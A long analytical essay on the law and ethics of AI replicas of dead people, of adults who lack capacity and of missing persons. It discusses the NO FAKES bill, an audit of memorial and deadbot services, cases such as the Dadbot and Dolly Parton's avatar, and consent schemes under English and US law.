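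The American NO FAKES bill would restrict tools for making replicas, sexual or not, but only if the tools are aimed at particular people. The version that the committee reported to the U.S. Senate would bar a company from knowingly offering a product "primarily designed" to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals". The company also could not offer a product that has little other commercial purpose, or promote one for that use. These rules would clearly cover an add-on trained on pictures of one actress. Damages against a private person would start at $5,000 per product, and against most companies at $25,000.

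The American bill would shield anyone who merely supplies a general tool, such as a video generator, from liability for the replicas that users publish with it. OpenAI could therefore have offered Sora without a consent rule, although it might still have been liable for replicas that people posted in the app. The supplier of a nudification app might also avoid liability for the tool, because the app works on any face the user uploads and was not designed around identified individuals. Neither the European ban nor the American bill would have required a general provider to refuse to make the videos of King.

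### What refusal by default would block

Refusal by default also stops uses that few people would call abuse. If general assistants had refused to play a dead relative, most of the bereaved people Li and Lan interviewed in China would have had to use something else. Stacey Wales could not have made the video of her dead brother with a service that followed the rule strictly, and a history teacher could not have shown a class a reconstruction of a suffragette's unfilmed speech.

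Supporters could allow private replicas and refuse public ones, as the Danish draft and the NO FAKES bill do. A provider can keep a mourner's avatar inside one account and disable sharing. This protects family use fairly well, though a user can still film the screen. It does not help teachers or artists, whose work is meant for an audience.

For historical figures, a provider could set a cut-off, such as a number of years after death. The right number is hard to choose. King had been dead for 57 years when the videos of him appeared, and two of his children were still alive to see them. A longer period, perhaps 100 years, would spare nearly all close relatives but would prevent teachers from generating videos of most twentieth-century figures.

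An opt-in rule would also limit satire, because a living politician who dislikes being mocked will never opt in. Consequence's *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* describes a hypothetical future in which half the image generators "will only make fun of Democrats" and the rest refuse to show real people at all. The American constitution restrains governments, so it does not stop companies from refusing such requests, and satirists can still hire an actor. But if a few companies supply most generators, and a president can put pressure on them, their refusals could restrict satire as much as a law would.

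The argument for opt-in rests on people's inability to object, so it does not require providers to refuse depictions of a serving president, who can object. A provider could refuse private individuals, children and the recently dead by default and allow satire of living politicians, which would reverse Sora's original arrangement.

### Models that no provider controls

The hardest objection concerns models that anyone can download. Once a developer releases such a model, the developer no longer sees what users request, and users can remove the safeguards or train an add-on from a small set of photographs. The EU regulation partly allows for this. The corrective measures it expects when users get round a safeguard must be reasonable for the system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". A developer might also argue that training an add-on counts as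 significant technical modification, so the developer is no longer responsible for the output. A regulator might disagree, given how little work an add-on takes.

Refusal by commercial providers would prevent many replicas. The people who made Martin Luther King Jr. wrestle Malcolm X typed a sentence into a popular app, and few of them would probably have collected photographs and trained a model to get the same joke. Someone who is obsessed with one dead girl, or who wants nude pictures of a particular neighbour, might do so. The rule would also push some harmless users towards open models. A widower refused by every commercial service can download one to hear his wife's voice again, but it will have no watermark or filter, and he will have nobody to complain to if a copy gets out.

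## Who can decide for the dead

A provider that refuses to imitate the dead still has to decide whose permission would lift the refusal. It could accept permission from the dead person, through instructions she left; the executor of her estate; or her close relatives. It could also make the decision itself or require no one's permission. Supporters of heirs' ownership would let the heirs decide, and supporters of the dignity view would follow the person's own wishes. Supporters of narrow bans would require no permission for most replicas.

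Almost everyone would put the person's own instructions first, but most people now dead never heard of deadbots and left no instructions about them. An executor is easy to identify and has a legal duty to carry out the will. But executors usually finish their job once they have paid the debts and distributed the property, and a replica can appear decades later. Relatives knew the person, but they may disagree, and a legal list of relatives can leave out whoever knew the person best, such as an unmarried partner. A provider is present whenever somebody uses its service to make a replica, but it earns money by allowing the replica.

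If nobody can decide for the dead, replicas of them may be either forbidden or almost always allowed. Read literally, the Danish draft forbids all replicas of dead people who did not agree while alive, because nobody else may authorise one. British law comes close to the opposite position, where nobody may object and nearly all replicas are allowed.

### What services tell outsiders

In practice, the person who uploads the material usually decides. For *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 93 services, collected up to 30 April 2026, that host memorials, imitate the dead or supply tools that people use for this. They read each service's public pages, such as the home page, terms, privacy policy and help pages, to find out who may create the imitation, who may object and how it can end. They coded information as "thin" when it was missing, ambiguous or generic.

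For 82 of the 93 services, there was little information about consent or authority, or about objections and redress. For 77, there was little about deletion or export. Fifty-three services relied on the uploader's word that the person represented had agreed, and another 12 did not make clear what they relied on. Only 14 prominently featured recordings that people make of themselves before they die.

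The 93 services include 17 for dead pets and 23 companion apps, voice tools and the like, all of which have little to do with dead people's likenesses. Of the 53 services for dead people, 24 only host memorial pages, and all 24 had thin information on consent or authority. So did 27 of the other 29, which range from recorded interviews to chatbots. The finding therefore holds for the services most relevant here, but it rests on far fewer than 93.

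A service with thin information on objections may still respond to complaints. Of the 82 such services, 52 had a general reporting process, 12 gave an email address and 18 showed no way to complain. Only 11 of the 93 services described a clear procedure for impersonation or removal. A dead person's sister may be able to complain through a general form without learning what evidence to send, who will read her complaint or whether the chatbot will be suspended in the meantime. When Drew Crecente used Character.AI's form, he at first received only a case number.

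The study has other limits. One person did nearly all the coding, so nobody knows how often a second coder would have disagreed. Shi and DiFranzo marked twenty services as low-confidence because their documentation was so poor, though leaving them out hardly changes the proportions. They opened no accounts and sent no objections, so a service that handles disputes well but doesn't publish its process would still count as thin. They searched mainly in English and could not describe the market in China, which is probably large. Spitale and Germani cite Chinese companies that animate a photograph of a dead relative for as little as 20 yuan, about three dollars, and an engineer who claimed to have "reunited" more than 600 families in this way.

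### Four replicas

Shi and DiFranzo also compare four well-known cases, which they chose because the cases differ.

After his father, John, received a terminal diagnosis, the American journalist James Vlahos recorded about twelve hour-long interviews with him, which came to some 200 pages of transcript. Vlahos then built the Dadbot, a program that matched a user's questions to stories, jokes, songs and audio clips from his father. John knew what his son was making, and most of what the Dadbot produced came from things he had actually said. When it had no suitable answer, users could tell.

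Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, made his own replica with the company Eternos. He recorded 300 phrases so the company could synthesise his voice, and he answered questions about his life and opinions. Unlike the Dadbot, his replica uses large language models to produce new sentences, so a listener cannot easily tell what Bommer said from what the software inferred. According to a German press report, the replica was to belong to his wife, who could delete it. She was not sure she would ever use it.

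Joshua Barbeau made a chatbot of his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, eight years after she died. He used Project December, a website that let users build chatbots of anyone, and supplied some of her old messages and a short description of her, which a language model used to imitate her. He found the conversations comforting. There is no public record that Pereira had agreed to this or that her family was asked. The company that intervened, OpenAI, had no connection with her. Spitale and Germani recount that it cut off the site's access to its model for a time, citing concern about bots that imitate real people without explicit consent. Project December later switched to its own models and still offers to "simulate the dead" for a fee.

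In the fourth case, strangers made AI videos of dead Chinese celebrities, which spread on short-video platforms in March 2024. In one, the singer Qiao Renliang greeted his fans. His father told a Chinese news outlet that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the video removed. Later reports said it had been removed, but Shi and DiFranzo could not confirm that every platform had done so or that nobody had uploaded it again.

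| Replica | Who agreed beforehand | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Dadbot | John Vlahos | his son, who built and kept it |
| Michael Bommer | Bommer himself | by the reported terms his wife, and in practice also Eternos |
| Jessica Pereira | nobody, as far as the public record goes | Barbeau, Project December and, for a time, OpenAI |
| Qiao Renliang | neither Qiao nor his family | the creators and platforms, or a court |

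The cases show that agreeing to a replica and deciding who controls it afterwards are separate questions, although a consent form combines them. John Vlahos and Bommer agreed to their replicas, but that did not settle what should happen if another relative objected, the company changed the model, or the person keeping the replica died. Qiao's parents had the clearest objection and the least control. They had a claim under China's Civil Code but could use it only after the video had reached his fans.

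### Deciding in advance

The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, did more than most people to decide in advance how his likeness could be used. The Hollywood Reporter reported in 2015 that his trust had passed the rights to his name and likeness to a charitable foundation and restricted commercial use of his image until August 2039, 25 years after his death. Without that restriction, California's statute would have allowed his successors to sell commercial use of his image during those years.

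The restriction binds the foundation, which holds Williams's rights, but not strangers who never signed it. If somebody makes an unauthorised film with a replica of him, any claim would come under California's statute, and the foundation would presumably have to bring it. The public protest against the Sora videos of him came from his daughter.

Whoopi Goldberg also put a provision against holograms in her will, according to Fox News, whose expert doubted in 2023 that celebrities could ever fully protect their likenesses after death. A court may treat a wish in a will as a nonbinding request, so a trust with an express prohibition is safer. An actor can also negotiate a film contract that forbids the studio from making a replica of him after he dies. If the contract has no such ban, California's AB 2602, passed in 2024, still prevents the studio from enforcing a vaguely worded clause that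 lets it use a replica in place of the performer's own work when the performer signed without representation by a lawyer or union.

People who are not performers are more likely to come across account settings. Google's Inactive Account Manager lets a user choose who receives her data, or whether Google deletes it, after a set period of inactivity. Facebook lets her name a "legacy contact" to look after her memorial page, or ask for her account to be deleted after her death. Under a uniform act that most American states have adopted, her choices in such a tool about disclosing her data generally override contrary instructions in her will.

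| What she leaves | Whom it binds | What it does about a stranger who has her photographs |
|---|---|---|
| A trust that forbids replicas | the trustees and whoever receives the rights | nothing by itself, but the holder can sue where the law recognises a right |
| A contract that forbids replicas | the company that signed it | nothing |
| Account settings | the platform, for that account | nothing about copies people already have |
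| Copyright in pictures and recordings she made | everyone, for those works | may stop him copying them, though courts have disagreed about AI training |

If the schoolteacher had left a trust forbidding any replica of her, the trustees would have no right to enforce under New York law, because her face had no commercial value when she died. The company selling sleeping pills could ignore the document. In Germany, her daughter would have her own right to refuse, and she would have to follow the document when using it. An instruction therefore protects the dead against strangers only where the law gives someone a claim to enforce it.

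To close this gap, Edina Harbinja and colleagues called in 2023 for an enforceable "do not bot me" clause in wills. To bind third parties, the clause would need a statute that makes it unlawful to ignore it, and probably a public register where providers could check for it. It would not protect young children or people who died before anyone offered them the choice.

### Dolly Parton

Instructions also have to be clear, and people change their minds. At a press conference in London in June 2023, reporters asked the country singer Dolly Parton about living on in artificial form, and she said she did not want the technology to keep her soul "grounded" on earth (LBC, *Dolly Parton on AI and not wanting to leave her soul*, 2023). That year she also told the newspaper Metro, "I hope nobody can ever replicate me or what I do."

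By August 2026 Parton was considering something close to it. *Dolly Parton working with avatar performance companies amid ongoing ‘health issues’* (Sugg, 2026) reported on 24 August that she had told People magazine she was talking to companies that create "avatar performances", and that the project was in the "early stages of development". It was apparently modelled on ABBA Voyage, the London show in which digital versions of the four members of ABBA perform. Parton died in Nashville on 25 August, aged 80.

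On 26 August her manager, Danny Nozell, said that her team would carry out the projects she had planned. IMG Licensing's announcement, *Dolly Parton's Team Shares Updates on Active Projects* (2026), lists an avatar show among them and assures fans that anything released through official channels has her "personal stamp". She may well have approved the idea, and her later statement should count for more than her earlier one. But the show had barely started, so she cannot have approved the finished version. Unless she left detailed instructions, somebody else will choose what the avatar says between songs.

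The public does not know who can decide for Parton. She had no children, and her husband died in 2025. A solicitor noted in the Law Gazette that the terms of any will or trust remain private. Nozell says that Parton chose the team herself. If the legal documents confirm this, her choice is a better basis for the team's authority than a statutory list of relatives. It could also leave her sisters and brothers with no say over her avatar.

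Fakes of Parton were common before she died. In the summer of 2025, Facebook pages about country music posted AI videos of her with links to fake news sites, according to *'I ain't dead yet!'*, a fact-check by the European Broadcasting Union's Spotlight. That October her sister Freida asked for prayers for her health, and AI pictures circulated of Parton on her deathbed with the singer Reba McEntire beside her. Parton answered within days in a two-minute video filmed on the set of a commercial. She said she was not dying and joked that both women in the picture looked as if they "need to be buried" (Sherman, 2025, *'I'm not dying'*).

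After her death, nobody could answer like that. On 27 August President Trump posted an AI image of himself with Parton. Gizmodo's *Dolly Parton’s Sister Asks People to Stop Posting AI Slop* (2026) points out that no photograph of the two together existed and that there seemed to be no evidence they had ever met. Trump had also claimed in a radio interview that she "really liked" him, according to The New Republic's *Trump Uses AI to Support His Fantasy That Dolly Parton Liked Him*. Relatives can dispute such a claim, but only Parton could have settled it. Other people posted videos of her arriving in heaven, and a YouTube video showed her singing with replicas of Elvis Presley and Whitney Houston. Many viewers called the YouTube video a "wonderful tribute".

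Her sister Stella disagreed. On 4 September she wrote on Instagram that the family found it hard to ignore "a tremendous amount of AI and endless garbage being posted everyday", and she asked people to show more compassion (Patton, 2026, *Dolly Parton's Sister Says 'Fake AI Garbage' Has Been Challenging to Ignore*). Under Tennessee law, the right to Parton's likeness passed to whoever inherited it. If that was a trust controlled by Parton's team, Stella has no more legal power over the heaven videos than any fan, and the team could license an avatar she dislikes.

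Fraud law already covers the scammers who, according to Gizmodo, used Parton's image in the days after her death. The tribute videos are harder to judge, because few viewers can have believed they were watching her in heaven and the makers probably meant well. If her own wishes should decide, her views on an official avatar are little help, since agreeing to a show she planned with people she chose doesn't imply consent to a stranger's cartoon of her afterlife.

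### When the provider is sold

A replica can change hands even if everybody agreed to it. Character.AI, which hosted the Crecente chatbot, announced bankruptcy in October 2026. In November, TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block a sale of users' chats. Early in December, a buyer won the platform at auction by bidding more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Character.AI said in its statement on the auction that the service would keep running and that users' data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

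That exception protects children who use the service. A chatbot an adult made of a dead child belongs to the adult's account, so it would presumably move to the new owner. If the company had never found the page with Jennifer Crecente's yearbook photograph, the sale would not have given anyone a reason to contact her father.

Under American bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids passing on personally identifiable information can sell it only after the court has appointed an ombudsman, held a hearing and approved the sale. But the Bankruptcy Code defines this information as details that individuals gave the company to obtain a product or service for themselves or their households. A dead woman's face uploaded by somebody else probably falls outside that definition.

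A new owner could also change the model behind a chatbot, relax the rules on impersonation or add advertisements to the conversation. It might still have to honour an earlier promise, such as the one that Bommer's wife could delete his replica, depending on the contract and on which obligations the court let it drop.

When a service closes, a mourner can lose a replica they want to keep. Of the 93 services in Shi and DiFranzo's audit, 15 offered a clear way to export material and 25 offered none. Even a full export may give a widower only the recordings he uploaded, since the voice that answers him depends on the company's software. Shi and DiFranzo want providers to explain, before anyone uploads anything, what users could recover if the service closed or changed its model. They do not propose a rule for when a service is sold. Such a rule could require the buyer to ask the right holder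 for permission again and switch the replica off if nobody replies, though this would also cut off mourners who miss an email.

### Mutual consent or relational authority

In 2024 Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, who study AI ethics at Cambridge, proposed a principle of mutual consent for deadbots, which are chatbots that imitate the dead. Under this principle, both the data donor, the person imitated, and the person who talks to the deadbot must have agreed to it. They distinguish both from the data recipient, who holds the donor's data after the donor's death. To show why the user's consent matters, they imagine a dying parent who secretly buys a long subscription to a deadbot of themselves to comfort the children. The children find the messages exhausting but cannot cancel the subscription because they did not sign the contract.

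Mutual consent is easy to state, and a provider can check for it before generating a likeness. It also protects people who die with no surviving family, because their silence counts as a refusal. But Spitale and Germani report that Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would accept the permission of the next of kin as a minimum. That exception comes close to letting relatives decide, so the objections to heirs who ignore the dead person's wishes still apply.

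Shi and DiFranzo think consent alone is not enough, because a person gives it once and the replica keeps changing. They propose "relational authority", in which authority over a replica is spread among the people, records, companies and audiences connected with it, and shifts as the replica changes or circulates. Under their scheme, a provider would record who made the replica and on what basis, and show users which words the person recorded and which the software inferred. Anyone with a real connection, such as a brother, or a former partner whose messages were used in training, could demand a review. The provider would have to keep the disputed material, explain the basis for the replica and give reasons for its decision. It could remove one photograph or pause the voice without deleting everything.

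Shi and DiFranzo's scheme gives people who object a right to a review but not a veto, and they do not say who should prevail in a dispute. If a son loves the avatar of his mother and a daughter hates it, the daughter can complain, but the company that charges the son a monthly fee decides. The scheme also depends on somebody noticing the replica and objecting, so it does not help a man who died without relatives or friends, whom a strict consent rule would protect.

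Shi and DiFranzo present relational authority as a supplement to consent, and the two often lead to the same answer. Neither would allow the videos of Qiao Renliang to stay up over his parents' objection if nobody had authorised them. They differ in two situations. In the first, a woman recorded hours of material for her own replica, and after her death her son wants it shut down because it tells stories about him. Under mutual consent he need not talk to it, but his sister may. Under relational authority he could ask the provider to remove the stories. In the second, a woman left no instructions and her whole family wants an avatar of her, like the one Christopher Pelkey's sister made of him. A strict consent rule would forbid it, while relational authority would let the provider record the family's reasons and go ahead.

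For replicas that strangers will see, requiring prior consent is currently easier to justify than relying on relational authority, which depends on providers handling objections properly. Only 11 of the 93 services published a clear procedure for doing so. For a private chatbot like Barbeau's, a strict consent rule seems too severe. It would have denied him conversations that comforted him in order to protect Pereira from words nobody else would have read if he had kept them to himself.

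This judgment could change with better evidence. Shi and DiFranzo suggest sending the same objections and deletion requests to many services and recording what proof each one demands, whether it pauses the replica and how long it takes. A system of reviews would be much more plausible if most services acted within days on a complaint from somebody without an account, but if most never replied, requiring permission beforehand would be the only worthwhile protection.

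Falling back on next of kin needs a different test. Researchers could ask several hundred people whether they would accept a replica of themselves after death, and on what terms, then ask each person's closest relative to guess the answers. If relatives guessed well, their permission would be a fair substitute for consent. If they mostly guessed what they themselves wanted, a provider relying on their permission would be following the relatives' wishes rather than the dead person's.

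## Adults who lack capacity and people who are missing

The law treats adults who lack capacity and people who have recently gone missing as alive, so the rights that California, Tennessee and Germany give to a dead person's heirs do not exist yet. A daughter who could stop an advertisement using her mother's likeness after her mother's death may have no clear power to stop it while her mother is alive with advanced dementia. Few rules on AI mention either group, so anyone who wants to refuse or permit a replica on their behalf has to rely on general laws about guardianship and absence, which legislators wrote with medical treatment, houses and bank accounts in mind.

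### Deciding for someone under English law

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* is the main statute in England and Wales for decisions on behalf of adults who lack capacity. It presumes that everyone has capacity. A person lacks it for a particular decision if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. Others must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to, and it can be enough if she remembers the information only briefly.

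The information relevant to a decision about a talking avatar would include the foreseeable consequences, such as the software producing sentences the person never said and strangers copying the video. A carer could show the person a ten-second sample of themselves speaking. Some people with moderate dementia would understand that better than a consent form, and their decision would then stand even if their family thought it unwise.

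If an adult lacks the capacity to decide how her likeness is used, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* leaves this term undefined because it has to cover so many kinds of decision, according to the Act's official notes. The decision-maker must consider her past and present wishes, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, and consult her carers where practicable. The Act does not rank past wishes above present ones, so a son deciding for a mother who always hated cameras but now delights in an avatar of herself would have to weigh her conflicting wishes.

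The son may have authority as his mother's attorney if she signed a lasting power of attorney while she had capacity. The power can cover her personal welfare, her property and affairs, or both. The Act's provisions on these powers do not mention images. Posting her picture looks like a welfare matter and selling a licence to use it looks like a property matter, so an attorney appointed for only one may lack authority over the other. A property attorney can also make only limited gifts, so the son could not simply give a company the copyright in her home videos.

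People with a severe learning disability since birth may never have been able to sign such a power. The Court of Protection can make the decision on their behalf or appoint a deputy to do so. The Act gives preference to a single decision by the court over appointing a deputy, and it bars deputies from "the exercise of any power (including a power to consent)" that belongs to the person. That clause probably concerns powers under trusts and similar arrangements, but under a broad reading only the court could consent to a replica.

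Carers with no legal appointment have some protection from liability for acts connected with care or treatment, if they reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity and that the act is in the person's best interests. This might protect a care worker who plays a resident a private video of her younger self to calm her, but it is very unlikely to protect a care home that puts the video in its brochure.

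All these rules bind only people who act on the woman's behalf, so they do not bind a stranger who uploads her portrait to an image generator. Her proxy can decide to object, but he needs another law, such as data protection law, to give the objection legal force.

### When a relative publishes the pictures

Sometimes the person publishing is a relative, as in the Court of Appeal case *Lioubov Macpherson v Sunderland City Council* (2025). Macpherson's daughter, whom the judges call FP, is in her mid-thirties and has a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia. In 2020 a judge ruled that FP could not make her own decisions about where to live, her care or her contact with other people. Macpherson disagreed and accused the professionals of mistreating FP.

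In June 2022 another judge ordered Macpherson not to record FP or publish any recording of her. She kept posting videos and telephone calls, arguing that she had pixelated the videos and that publicity was the only way left to protect her daughter. After watching the recordings, the judge concluded that she was manipulating FP into fearing her carers. He found no evidence that FP knew her conversations were online. In January 2023 he gave Macpherson a 28-day suspended sentence. A year later, after she reposted some of the same material, he sentenced her to three months in prison and activated the earlier sentence. The Court of Appeal upheld this in September 2025.

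In the first judgment on sentence, the judge said that punishing a relative was difficult because sending Macpherson to prison might distress the daughter whom the order was meant to protect. Enforcing the order also depended on a local authority that was already in court over FP's care and brought the breaches back to the judge. Most people who lack capacity have nobody already in court who could do this for them.

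In *Southern Health NHS Foundation Trust v AB* (2019), a Court of Protection case, a son had filmed his mother in her room, and Mail Online intended to publish the video. The judge barred publication because the mother lacked capacity, viewers could identify her even with pixelation, and the video would intrude on her private life. The son could still ask the court to lift the order.

Both cases concerned real recordings. The order against Macpherson covered "any video or audio recording of FP", and a relative under a similar order could argue that a generated video is not a recording of anybody. Judges should now name digital replicas in such orders as well. There is little good evidence on how often relatives make replicas of people with dementia, or publish real footage of them without asking them. FP's case did not involve dementia.

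Researchers who film people with dementia seek advice or consent from someone else and also check whether the person is willing, a practice that families could copy. For *Nurturing Attentiveness*, a study of personal care for people with advanced dementia, relatives or close friends advised whether each person would probably have agreed to take part, and the researcher sought the person's own permission or assent before every filming. In a hospital study, *Using Video-Reflexive Ethnography to Engage Hospital Staff to Improve Dementia Care*, proxies consented for patients who lacked capacity. The researcher, Hung, reminded patients before each session that they could withdraw, and watched for signs that they wanted to. Under the protocol for *Exploring the Experiences of Times Without Care and Encounters*, a Swiss and German study, a person's evident refusal outweighs a legal representative's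 consent.

For replicas, this practice would require agreement from both the proxy and the person depicted. Assent works in these studies because the person is present when the camera comes out and can turn away. Software needs only old photographs, so she has no chance to refuse unless the family creates one, for instance by showing her a draft and watching her reaction before anyone else sees it.

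### Supported decision-making

English law lets someone else decide for a person who cannot. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which Britain ratified in 2009, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them the support they need to use it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention called on states to replace systems in which one person decides for another. It said that if supporters cannot find out what someone wants despite significant efforts, they should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than the person's best interests.

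The committee's view does not bind governments, and some reject it. Ireland has moved partway toward it. Under a 2015 act, in force since April 2023, people can appoint an assistant or a co-decision-maker, but a court can still appoint a representative to decide for them.

Suppose a man with a learning disability does not fully understand what an avatar is, but objects to his sister's plan to use one of him in a charity's fundraising film. In England, if she is his proxy, she must consider his objection but could still conclude that the film is in his best interests. Under the committee's reading of Article 12, his objection would normally settle the matter. Critics of that reading worry about people who refuse life-saving operations, but that worry applies much less here because refusing an avatar would do him almost no harm.

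Agreement is harder to assess than refusal. If a man loves the idea of a film that uses his likeness, somebody still has to judge whether he understands that strangers may mock it, and a sister who wants it made can steer his answer. *Making my voice and owning its future* (Preece, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes how helpers can alter what a person says. Jamie Preece, who has cerebral palsy and uses a communication device, relied for 36 years on people who interpreted his speech and gestures. They often changed his words, and might replace his swearing with something politer. He has since filled several pages of his device with ways to swear. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires safeguards against undue influence and conflicts of interest, and a supporter who earns money from a person's avatar has such a conflict.

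### Voices recorded in advance

Some people who expect to lose their speech have a replica of their voice made while they can still decide. In voice banking, a person records samples of her speech so that software can later read typed text aloud in her voice. Ian Barry, an Australian film and television director with motor neurone disease, first tried this in 2024, about 16 years after his speech began to slur. Barry and El-Wahsh (2025) recount in *Banking on My Voice* that he recorded 50 set phrases, and the resulting voice was as slow and slurred as his own had become. In 2025 ElevenLabs' software recreated his earlier voice from a short recording made before his illness. Barry advises others to record their voices early.

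In the feasibility study *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, clinicians cloned patients' voices before major tongue surgery. Brief clinic recordings were enough to make clones that voice-recognition software generally scored as close to the patient's own speech. The process ran offline on one clinician's workstation, so no outside company had to hold the voice data.

A woman with motor neurone disease who asks for a replica of her voice chooses what it says, but she may lose that control. The disease sometimes brings a form of dementia, and a husband who can operate the device could then make her voice say anything, including "yes" to a contract. She agreed to the replica for her own messages, and she may no longer be able to withdraw that agreement. When it first records her, a clinic could ask who may use the voice if she loses capacity, for what purposes, and when to delete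 it. In England, anyone later making decisions on her behalf would have to consider her written answer.

Voice banking offers less to people who have never spoken. Preece uses a ready-made voice that many other people share, and he now regards it as his own. Others assumed that, as a proud Yorkshireman, he would want a newer voice with a Yorkshire accent, but he rejected it because the accent came from the wrong part of the county. A well-meaning proxy might easily have chosen that voice for him.

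### What the NO FAKES bill leaves out

The American NO FAKES bill covers adults who lack capacity, as it does everyone else. It provides for others to act for children and the dead but includes little about who can act for these adults.

The text that the committee reported to the U.S. Senate in June 2026 requires "the applicable individual" to sign a licence for a living adult. The version introduced in May also allowed an authorised representative to sign. The committee kept that option for minors and for the right holders of dead people, but dropped it for living adults. Under a literal reading, nobody could license a replica of a woman with advanced dementia, not even an attorney she chose while she was well.

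The change may be aimed at agents and managers who sign for performers. It would prevent a greedy guardian from selling the likeness of the woman with dementia while she is alive. But if a retired singer had appointed her daughter as attorney so that a replica of her voice could appear on a charity record, it would also prevent the daughter from licensing the replica. The signature rule does not apply if a collective bargaining agreement on digital replicas governs the licence, so a union actor might have less protection than someone not covered by such an agreement.

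A guardian could dispute the literal reading. The bill counts as a right holder anyone who has acquired the power to authorise replicas "through a license, inheritance, or otherwise", and the guardian could argue that "otherwise" covers his appointment. But the committee added that nobody can take the right from a living person by court order or other legal process, which weighs against this argument. The guardian could reply that he is signing for the owner, as guardians do with leases, rather than taking the right, and a court would have to decide.

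The NO FAKES bill's list of people who may sue has a similar gap. It names the right holder, a minor's parent or guardian and, for recording artists, companies with certain exclusive contracts, but not the guardian of an adult who lacks capacity. Rule 17(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure probably fills this gap, because it lets a guardian or conservator sue for an incompetent person. The DEFIANCE Act, a separate bill on sexual forgeries, expressly mentions incapacitated people. Removal notices under the NO FAKES bill are simpler, since anyone authorised to act for the right holder can sign one.

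Most likely, a guardian could object to a replica but could not license one. This division is sensible, whether or not the drafters intended it, because a guardian can withdraw a mistaken objection, but nobody can recall a video that thousands of people have copied.

A licence signed before a person loses capacity could still cause problems afterwards. For example, a woman who signed one at 60 and lost capacity at 62 could remain bound until she was 70. Replicas made under the licence could stay in use after that if its terms allowed it.

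### Before a court presumes someone dead

Nobody can make decisions for a missing person under the Mental Capacity Act merely because they are missing, since as far as anyone knows they still have capacity. A welfare attorney can act only if the person lacks capacity or the attorney reasonably believes that they do. Solicitors Journal's *Missing, presumed*, written before the present law, advises against using any power of attorney unless somebody knows that the person is alive. According to the official notes in the Ministry of Justice's *Presumption of Death Act 2013*, a disappearance does not change who owns or controls a person's property and affairs.

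The UK's *Guardianship (Missing Persons) Act 2017*, in force since 2019, partly solves the problem for a missing person's money and property. The High Court can appoint a guardian once the person has been missing for 90 days, or earlier if a decision about their property is urgent. The appointment lasts up to four years, and the court can make another. The guardian must act in the missing person's best interests and consider any wishes they expressed.

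The guardian's authority covers "property and financial affairs". The Act does not mention images, but it allows the guardian to bring lawsuits and counts a legal claim as property. If a company used the missing woman's face to sell sleeping pills, her guardian could argue that her claim for compensation is part of her property. If a stranger published a video in which she appeared to confess to an affair, the main injury would be to her dignity, and it is doubtful that her guardian could demand the video's removal.

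Under the UK's *Presumption of Death Act 2013*, anyone can apply to the High Court for a declaration that a missing person is presumed dead if the person is thought to have died or has not been known to be alive for at least seven years. The declaration ends the appointment of the missing person's guardian.

| Stage in England and Wales | Who controls her money | Who clearly controls her image |
|---|---|---|
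| First 90 days | nobody, unless the court accepts that a decision is urgent | nobody |
| After 90 days | a guardian, if the court appoints one | nobody, though a guardian might sue for compensation |
| After a declaration of presumed death | her executor or whoever administers her estate | nobody, and data-protection law presumably no longer covers her |

In US states where heirs own a dead person's likeness, parents who want that right over their missing adult son's face must first ask a court to treat him as dead, which many would find unbearable. The NO FAKES bill would leave them in the same position, but if the son came home, it would let him sue within three years of the day he discovered a replica of himself or should have discovered it.

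A missing adult may also not want to be found. Researchers have studied how people with dementia, some of whom go missing repeatedly, feel about public alerts. People interviewed for *A balancing act* said families typically do not discuss consent to these alerts beforehand. In *Implications of Public Disclosure of Personal Information in a Mobile Alert App*, one person with dementia wanted as many people as possible to look, while another asked what would happen if somebody had only wanted a few days alone. A police officer spoke of "a right to be missing". Families could discuss generated images when they discuss consent to alerts.

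### Pictures that help a search and pictures that mislead it

Families and police made artificial pictures of missing people long before generative AI. In age progression, an artist estimates what a missing child looks like now from the child's last photograph and pictures of relatives at the child's current age. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American nonprofit, generally updates such pictures every two years until the child would be 18, and every five years after that. In 2012 London's Metropolitan Police published a picture of Madeleine McCann, who had disappeared in Portugal at age three, as she might have looked at nine.

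Image generators make it easier to picture how a missing person might look today. In 2023 the Associated Press reported on Santiago Barros, an Argentine publicist who used the image generator Midjourney to show what babies stolen under the military dictatorship might look like as adults, based on photographs of their abducted parents. The Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo, who have searched for these children since the 1970s, welcomed the attention but warned that only a DNA test could identify anyone. A generator produces a plausible face whether or not the missing person looks like it, so searchers who trust the picture may overlook the real person.

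An age-progressed picture would probably count as a digital replica under the NO FAKES bill, since it is realistic, computer-generated and recognisable. A missing adult cannot authorise it, so a mother looking for her son would have to rely on an exclusion, perhaps the one for bona fide news and public-affairs accounts. In practice she would face little risk, because the right to sue belongs to her son. A woman who fled a violent husband has more to fear from such a picture, because it could help him recognise her.

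In December 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were altering photographs from social media and using them as false "proof of life" in ransom demands. The pictures sometimes lacked the person's tattoos or scars or had the wrong body proportions, and the senders sometimes used disappearing messages to give relatives little time to check. In many of these scams the supposed hostage is not missing, but the FBI also cautioned people who post about a missing relative that scammers may contact them with false information.

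Fake sightings could waste searchers' time. A generated picture of a missing man at a railway station would draw police there, and each false lead would make genuine photographs harder to believe. There is little evidence on how often this happens. English law already covers the clearest cases as fraud, wasting police time or knowingly sending false messages to cause harm.

Those offences probably don't cover the TikTok videos of missing children narrating their own deaths, because such videos need not deceive anyone. The videos used the children for entertainment, but the same technique can also be used to search for missing people. In 2021 the British charity Missing People ran an appeal on digital billboards, where the faces of missing people moved and smiled to hold passers-by's attention. Parents can at least claim to speak for a young child, but no relative has the same standing for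 a missing adult.

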